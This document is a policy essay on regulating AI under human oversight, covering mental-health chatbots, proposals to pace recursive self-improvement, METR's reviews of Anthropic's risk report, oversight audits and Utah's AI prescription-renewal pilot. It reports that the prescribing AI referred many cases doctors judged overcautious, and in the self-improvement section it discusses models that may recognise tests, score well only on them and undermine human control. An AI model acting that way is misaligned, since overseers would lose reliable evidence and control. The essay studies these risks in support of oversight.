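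Unlike a national blackout, though, many of the failures are common enough to study. In a randomised trial that Heinz and colleagues published in 2025, 106 adults with depression, anxiety or a risk of eating disorders used a purpose-built chatbot called Therabot for four weeks. Their symptoms improved more than those of 104 people on a waiting list. The trial does not show whether the chatbot was as good as a therapist, and it was too small to measure the chatbot's effect on suicide.

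Staff also monitored the conversations. They stepped in 15 times because a participant seemed to be in danger and 13 times to correct something inappropriate the chatbot had written. Participants sent about 260 messages each, so staff intervened about once per 1,000 messages. Reading 1,000 messages at ten seconds each takes nearly three hours. That is expensive for an app, but if it prevents a suicide, it is cheap compared with therapy. The trial doesn't show how often the interventions prevented harm, and staff acted after the chatbot had replied.

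A ban does the most harm where people have no therapist. More than 100 million Americans live in places that the federal government designates as short of mental health professionals. Some of them will turn to general-purpose chatbots, which may fall outside the Illinois Act if nobody offers them as therapy. The law would then prohibit a product that has passed a clinical trial but leave an untested one available.

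In 2025, Utah chose a weaker rule that lets mental health chatbots operate but requires them to disclose that they are AI and restricts advertising and the sale of users' data. Disclosure does little for someone in a crisis, so the rule seems too weak to prevent the worst harm. A better rule would require evidence from trials, automatic detection of danger and a qualified person on call. Lawmakers could still require live supervision for patients at high risk.

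The Illinois Act is defensible as a precaution while there is little evidence, but it gives products that perform well no way to gain permission. State officials also said it would protect the jobs of behavioural health workers. That aim may explain why the Act forbids even supervised conversations, which are hard to object to on safety grounds alone.

Someone who accepts all this evidence might still support the Act because they think a state should not let companies experiment on distressed people. Someone else might think that an adult who knows the risks and cannot find a therapist should be free to choose the chatbot.

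### AI systems that develop further AI

AI companies use their models to write code, filter data and help design the next generation of models. In the extreme case, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without human intervention or understanding. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this "full" recursive self-improvement. AI cannot yet do it, but Amodei thinks it may be able to soon.

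In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argued that companies must slow the improvement of AI so that work on its risks can keep up. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined legislation that would require companies to assess the risks each time they began training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee. The government could block training or release if the risk to the public was unacceptable.

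Amodei also proposed a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help improve later ones. These proposals would put people over the loop, where they set limits and review whole models without having to approve each step a model takes. The waiting period would give them time to do this.

In the worst case, people permanently lose control of AI systems. A flawed model could also pass its flaw on to its successors, so the models' failures would not be independent.

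Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists similar limitations: the company's models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and dangerous abilities may change suddenly as models grow.

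Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed that report for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. In October they tentatively agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, not because of safeguards or training. If limited ability is the main protection, it weakens with each new model. They also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

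In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) reached a similar conclusion about automated research. It agreed that the catastrophic risk had been low in July, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also found that the models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

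It is less clear whether evaluators reduce the danger. METR's October review relied solely on Anthropic's report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, though it removed nothing. The November reviewers had much more access, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions, but outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning behind them. A regulator with a legal right to the evidence would not depend on the company's permission.

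The downside of a wait depends on how much it slows progress. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These figures come from a forecasting model with wide uncertainty. If they are about right, the wait would have little downside but would also do little for safety, because two more months of safety research help only if researchers are already close to a solution.

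The obvious weaker alternative to a ban is voluntary action. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment, far shorter than the period its chief executive recommends for everyone. The Straits Times attributes the difference to pressure from investors to release models and keep pace with competitors. Lifland estimates that a 14-day wait, maintained throughout, would delay automated research by about two weeks. A company that waits alone also falls behind competitors that don't, which is one of the clearer reasons for a law that binds all of them.

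A ban on full recursive self-improvement is easier to justify than a ban on AI assistance in research. No company can yet do it, so forbidding it would give up almost nothing today, and the harm it might prevent is among the most serious anyone has proposed. But full recursive self-improvement is hard to define. If a company's models do all the research and an engineer approves a summary, a human has intervened but may have understood very little. The waiting period avoids this problem, since a regulator can count days more easily than it can measure understanding. For assistance short of full automation, the answers support conditions backed by a power to stop the work.

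### The regulatory capture objection

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes regulation to serve itself, for example by imposing costs that keep out competitors. David Sacks, a co-chair of the president's science and technology council, made this charge against Amodei's plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports his argument that big laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many small companies that build custom models cannot.

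The arithmetic supports Sacks if the rules apply to everyone. A compliance bill of $20 million a year is 0.1 per cent of the budget of a company that spends $20 billion, but half the budget of one that spends $40 million. A law could avoid most of this burden on smaller companies by covering only models above a certain level of ability, and Amodei's outline is about frontier models. But that would exempt smaller models that anyone can download and modify, which safety advocates worry about.

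Parts of the plan do not fit the charge well. The waiting period falls most heavily on whoever has the strongest model. Companies that want protection from regulators often ask for one lenient national law, whereas Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies that comply to remain liable for harm. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) supports both points, though it calls Anthropic's approach to safety "woefully inadequate".

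A self-interested proposal can still be good, so a legislator should judge the rule by its effects. The company's interest is a reason not to let it write the details. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow, and questions whether the industry should police itself. That criticism is a better argument for independent regulation than for leaving the companies alone.

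### Disagreements that better evidence would not settle

Critics who take the danger as seriously as Amodei does still disagree with him about a pause. Amodei rejects one as infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and careful companies can make the risks very small. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years, longer than America's lead over China, so he wants a pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international slowdown. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where slowing down is not enough and the driver has to stop. The dispute is partly about forecasts that time may test. It is also about how much risk of catastrophe anyone may impose on the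 rest of the world in return for cures and wealth, which a review by METR cannot settle.

People also mean different things by control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo et al., 2026) defines it as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which doesn't require commanding every machine. By that definition, a city that decides to halve its road deaths and does so with driverless cars is in control of its roads, even though nobody watches the cars. A resident who thinks control means that a person can overrule each machine would say the city has given up control. Residents who disagree about this could accept the same crash statistics and still vote differently on a ban.

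## Writing a rule that can be checked, tightened and relaxed

Whether legislators choose a ban or a set of conditions, an inspector must be able to tell whether a company is complying, and a regulator must know when to tighten the rule or relax it. Suppose a state agency uses software to find people who no longer qualify for a disability benefit. The law requires a caseworker to approve each decision to stop a payment until the agency shows that the software can safely act alone. The people drafting that law have eight choices to make, roughly in this order:

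| Choice | Wording an inspector could check |
|---|---|
| Harm to prevent | People losing a benefit they are entitled to |
| Decisions covered | Every decision to stop or cut a payment, but not approvals or increases |
| The overseer's powers, training, time and workload | Sees the whole file, can keep a payment going without a manager's consent, has passed a test on past cases, and handles at most 60 files a day |
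| Evidence that lifts supervision | Independent auditors find no wrongful stops in 600 randomly chosen decisions |
| Events that restore it | More than 1 per cent of a month's audited stops are wrong, or the supplier changes the software without a new test |
| Reports | Monthly figures on stops, overrides, successful appeals and test results, and serious faults within 72 hours |
| Review date | The rule expires after three years unless the legislature renews it |
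| Liability | The agency repays what people lost, and caseworkers who followed the procedure are not personally liable |

The harm comes first because it determines which decisions need a caseworker. If the aim is to protect claimants, nobody has to approve an increase. If the legislature also wants to prevent overpayments, caseworkers will have many more files to read and less time for each.

An overseer also needs real power to disagree. A caseworker who needs a manager's signature to reject the software's advice, but not to accept it, will probably accept it. According to Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability* (2026), legal scholar Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta proposes four conditions for effective control: the person must have the relevant information, understand how the system works, have a real chance to contradict it, and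 be able to intervene. A caseworker with sixty files to review in a seven-hour day has seven minutes for each, which may be too little for a thick medical file.

The figure of 600 decisions comes from the zero-failure rule: if auditors find no errors in 600 decisions, they can rule out an error rate above 0.5 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. The threshold for restoring supervision is higher, at 1 per cent, so that one unlucky month is less likely to reverse the decision. If auditors check 200 stops a month and the true error rate is 0.5 per cent, they will still find three or more errors about once a year and restore supervision needlessly. If the true rate rises to 2 per cent, they have about a three in four chance of noticing in any month.

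Restoring supervision also requires trained staff. An agency that has dismissed its caseworkers can't bring them back in a week, so the rule should require the agency to either keep enough trained staff or switch the software off.

### Detecting oversight in name only

The most direct test is to plant errors. An inspector puts 200 wrong recommendations into the caseworkers' ordinary queue and makes sure that none takes effect. The caseworkers catch 120, so c, the share of errors they correct, is 60 per cent. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 percentage points. The 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from roughly 53 to 67 per cent. If the law requires a catch rate of 60 per cent, it should specify whether the estimate or the lower end of the interval must reach that figure.

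Caseworkers could catch all 200 errors by rejecting every recommendation, so the inspector must also measure f, the share of correct recommendations that caseworkers override. If f is 2 per cent, the caseworkers reduce the number of errors only when the software is wrong more than about 3.2 per cent of the time.

The average can hide poor performance on the worst errors. Suppose 20 of the 200 planted errors would have left someone with no income, and the caseworkers catch 12. That is also 60 per cent, but with only 20 errors the interval runs from about 36 to 81 per cent. An inspector who cares most about those errors should plant more of them.

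Planted errors should also be rare, since people look harder when they expect mistakes. At one per 100 files, a team of 20 caseworkers would need about 17 working days to come across all 200. Inspectors can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of, so the result may overstate how well the team catches errors.

Companies often report the override rate, because software can count it automatically. A low rate alone doesn't show how many errors get through. Suppose two agencies each report that caseworkers override 1 per cent of recommendations. At one agency the software is wrong 1 per cent of the time and the caseworkers catch every error. At the other it is wrong 10 per cent of the time and they catch only one error in ten, which leaves 900 errors in every 10,000 decisions. A sudden change in the rate is still a good reason to run a planted-error test.

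Time per case is just as easy to record. If the log shows that someone approved a 40-page file in six seconds, they didn't review it. But a long time doesn't prove that they did, and if the law sets a minimum, people may just leave the file open while they do something else.

None of these measures shows directly whether the human reduces harm. For that, auditors have to compare outcomes with and without the human. An agency could let a random share of decisions take effect without review, but telling a 3 per cent error rate from a 2 per cent one would take about 3,800 decisions in each group, and some people would wrongly lose their benefits. It is often safer for the agency to log each recommendation before the caseworker sees it. Auditors can then take one sample of files, work out the right answers, and count the errors before and after review. This doesn't work for a truck, because once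 a human takes over, auditors can't see what the truck would have done.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is trying staged permission in medicine, as California is with vehicles. Since January 2026, an AI system from the company Doctronic has handled requests to renew prescriptions for about 190 drugs, for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression. The stages appear in Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025:

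| Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|
| First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy |
| Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| All later patients | 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month |

The 250 patients are little more than one per drug. If none of them suffered a harmful error, the zero-failure rule would exclude only error rates above 1.2 per cent. The law firm Hooper Lundy's *Utah Launches Nation's First State-Approved AI Prescription Refill Program* (2026) describes the requirement as 250 prescriptions in each drug class, which would be a much stronger test, but the agreement doesn't require that.

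The AI may not prescribe anything new, change a dose or renew a controlled drug. It checks the patient's identity, a photograph of the label or bottle, and a national prescription database, then asks about side effects, other medicines and recent illness. Complicated or conflicting cases go to a doctor, and patients and pharmacists can ask for one at any point. Doctronic must report every month on agreement rates, complaints and any harm it learns of. The permission lasts 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more, and the state can end it at any time for any reason.

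The agreement requires Doctronic to measure how often doctors agree with the AI but sets no minimum rate. Utah was stricter with its next company, Legion Health, which renews psychiatric prescriptions. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, doctors must agree with Legion's AI in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 requests and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000.

In the first five months, Doctronic's AI recommended renewal in 72 per cent of cases and referred the rest to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with 91 per cent of the recommended renewals and wanted more information about the others, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. They thought 31 per cent of the referrals were overcautious. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the first or a second doctor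 approved the renewal in 97 per cent of cases.

The method behind the 97 per cent figure favoured the AI. The second doctor looked only at cases the first had questioned, so the second review could only raise the figure. If second doctors had also checked the approved cases and questioned 9 per cent of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83 per cent of all cases. The reviewers were also Doctronic's own physicians, judging from information the AI had collected. If the AI never asked about a new symptom, the doctor might not have known about it. The state could test for this by sending in actors with scripted medical histories, some of which include a good reason to refuse.

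Agreement is also an awkward pass mark because doctors disagree among themselves. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's medical board, reports that doctors agree with the AI about as often as they agree with one another. If careful doctors differ in 9 per cent of cases, a company can reach 98 per cent agreement most easily by choosing lenient reviewers. Legion's narrower list of drugs may produce fewer disagreements, but a count of harmful errors would be a better test for either company.

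About three months in, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Outside testers who tried to misuse the system had found possible weaknesses. The office had no robust evidence yet that patients benefited.

Doctors' groups object to the programme. In April, 11 of the 14 members of the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend it. They had learned of it only after it launched, and they argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust a dose or notice a side effect. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) adds that doctors use expiring prescriptions to get patients in for a check-up.

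Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that officials refused to suspend the programme because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That answers the board's concerns only for the first stage. The American College of Physicians (2026), more concerned with what comes after it, wrote that agreement rates alone cannot establish safety and asked the board to oppose autonomous renewals until independent evidence supports them.

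The programme's defenders can reply that without it, patients often wouldn't get a careful consultation. According to Doctronic's proposal, clinicians often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient, and all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least some areas. A patient who can't get an appointment may run out of medicine.

The state changed the pilot in response to experience and criticism. It began an independent evaluation, removed one drug and clarified the liability terms. It also improved the requirements on health records, which it had examined in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026). The company had expected to move to full automation soon, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), but seven months after the launch the state still had doctors reviewing every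 renewal.

### Sandboxes and real-world testing

Utah's programme is a regulatory sandbox, in which a regulator lets a company try something for a limited time under close watch. Utah can waive state rules for the trial, whereas the sandboxes in the EU's AI Act mainly offer supervised help with complying. In the EU, the company develops and tests its system under a plan agreed with the authority, which gives guidance and writes a report at the end. A company that follows the plan and the guidance in good faith does not face fines for breaking the Act. It must still pay for any harm it causes, and the authority can stop the trial if it finds a serious risk that the company cannot reduce.

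The Act also lets companies test many high-risk systems on real people outside a sandbox for up to six months, with one extension of up to six more. The company needs the authority's approval, which it may get by default if the authority doesn't answer within 30 days and national law allows this. Participants must usually give informed consent. Qualified people must oversee the test, and the company must be able to reverse or disregard the system's decisions.

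These conditions suit a trial of loan software, since a bank can correct a wrongful refusal. They provide poor evidence about how the software would run without supervision, because the trial requires supervision. A company could still log the system's decisions before anyone intervenes and have auditors judge them later.

There is little evidence that sandboxes make products safer. One of the better studies, "Inside the Regulatory Sandbox" (2020) by Giulio Cornelli and colleagues, found that firms entering the British financial regulator's sandbox went on to raise about 15 per cent more capital than comparable firms. That suggests investors value a regulator's attention, but it doesn't show that customers suffered less harm. Sandboxes can also expand before there is good evidence that they work. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) reports that by October 2026 the state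 had four AI pilots in medicine and two large health systems had signed on. Officials had also asked the medical board to help assess about 40 more proposals.

### Who takes the blame

In "Moral Crumple Zones" (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can end up taking the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. She compared the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it rather than the people inside.

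After the Uber crash in Tempe, prosecutors decided in 2019 that there was no basis for charging the company, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The operator could have prevented the death by watching the road, but had no say in Uber's decisions about crew size, supervision and braking. In medicine, patients as well as clinicians can take the blame, according to research cited in *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025).

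Misplaced blame also gives companies bad incentives. Suppose a company could prevent $1 million of harm to its customers each year by spending $300,000 on extra reviewers. If the customers can claim only against an individual reviewer with few assets, the company saves money by not hiring them. If the company must pay for the harm, hiring them saves it $700,000. If the extra reviewers would prevent only $100,000 of harm, a liable company has reason to spend the money on something more useful, such as better software.

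The operator controls the reviewers' workload and the maker controls the software, so both should bear some of the cost. The law could let victims recover everything from the operator, which could then claim a share from the maker. Victims then wouldn't have to work out which company was at fault. Silva Urdaneta is more cautious about fault-based claims. If a reviewer lacked control, a court should ask who did control the conditions that mattered, and whether they caused the harm, rather than automatically blame the company.

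Liability does little when the damage exceeds what a company can pay, or when victims don't know that software harmed them. Legislators can require insurance to deal with the first problem, but they still need audits for the second. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which applies to products sold from 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and doesn't require victims to prove fault. It covers injury and damaged property, but not the loss from a wrongly refused loan.

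Utah kept patients' right to sue Doctronic. It also agreed not to discipline doctors merely for being the named prescriber on renewals the AI handled, which reduces the risk of a moral crumple zone. But Doctronic's terms of service originally disclaimed liability, and although the company says it has malpractice insurance for its AI, courts have not settled who is liable for an AI's prescribing errors, according to Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*.

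### Humanwashing

Companies sometimes advertise a "human in the loop" to make a system sound safe. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) compares this to greenwashing, or exaggerating how green a product is, and argues that the word "loop" is misleading. In a robot, information flows from the sensors to a controller and instructions flow back, so a person can be part of a real loop, but a decision about a loan has no such return path. Readers also can't tell from the phrase what the person sees, when they can step in or whether they change anything.

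The law can encourage humanwashing. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. Wilson and colleagues point out that this exclusion gave companies a reason to claim that a human was in the loop without explaining what the human did.

They advise asking what effect the human has and what work shows it. If no effect is evident, they consider the claim likely to be humanwashing. Regulators could usefully ask companies the same questions, but the effect may not be evident only because nobody has measured it, as at many organisations with competent reviewers. Abandoning the loop metaphor wouldn't solve the problem, since a company can make an equally empty promise of "expert review". A legislature could instead require any company that advertises human oversight to publish its latest results from planted-error tests.

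### Common drafting failures

Nearly everyone agrees that oversight should be "meaningful", but the word is vague enough that people can disagree about what it requires. A company can call its oversight meaningful because its reviewers are experienced, and a claimant can argue that it isn't because they have 20 seconds per file. A court may take years to decide who is right. Legislators can keep the word as a statement of purpose if they also list the reviewers' powers, their maximum workload and the test that a company must pass.

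Technology can overtake a fixed threshold. A statute that requires human approval until software errs less than 2 per cent of the time may be sensible for today's caseworkers but too lenient once better software is available. A permanent approval duty can become too strict, because human approval can start to add errors as the software improves. It is safer for the statute to set the principle, such as "no more wrongful stops than under the best available alternative", and have a regulator update the number every year and publish the reasons. This gives the regulator more discretion, so the legislature should keep a review date of its own.

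**Permissions that are hard to withdraw.** A company that has invested in unsupervised operation will fight to keep it, and a regulator that must prove harm in court before acting may wait too long. Utah avoids this problem by keeping the power to cancel for any reason, though a company may hesitate to invest in a service the state can close at any time. A fair compromise is to let the regulator suspend a system immediately on stated grounds and give the company a quick hearing afterwards. Long waivers make the problem worse. The proposed federal SANDBOX Act would allow waivers of up to ten years, during which a company might replace its software many times.

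A legal power to withdraw permission can also become useless in practice. If 50,000 patients come to rely on an AI for prescription renewals and local clinics have cut staff to match, switching it off could leave people without their medicine. Before it removes supervision, a regulator should therefore require a tested plan for returning the work to people, and limit the number of patients to what that plan can handle.
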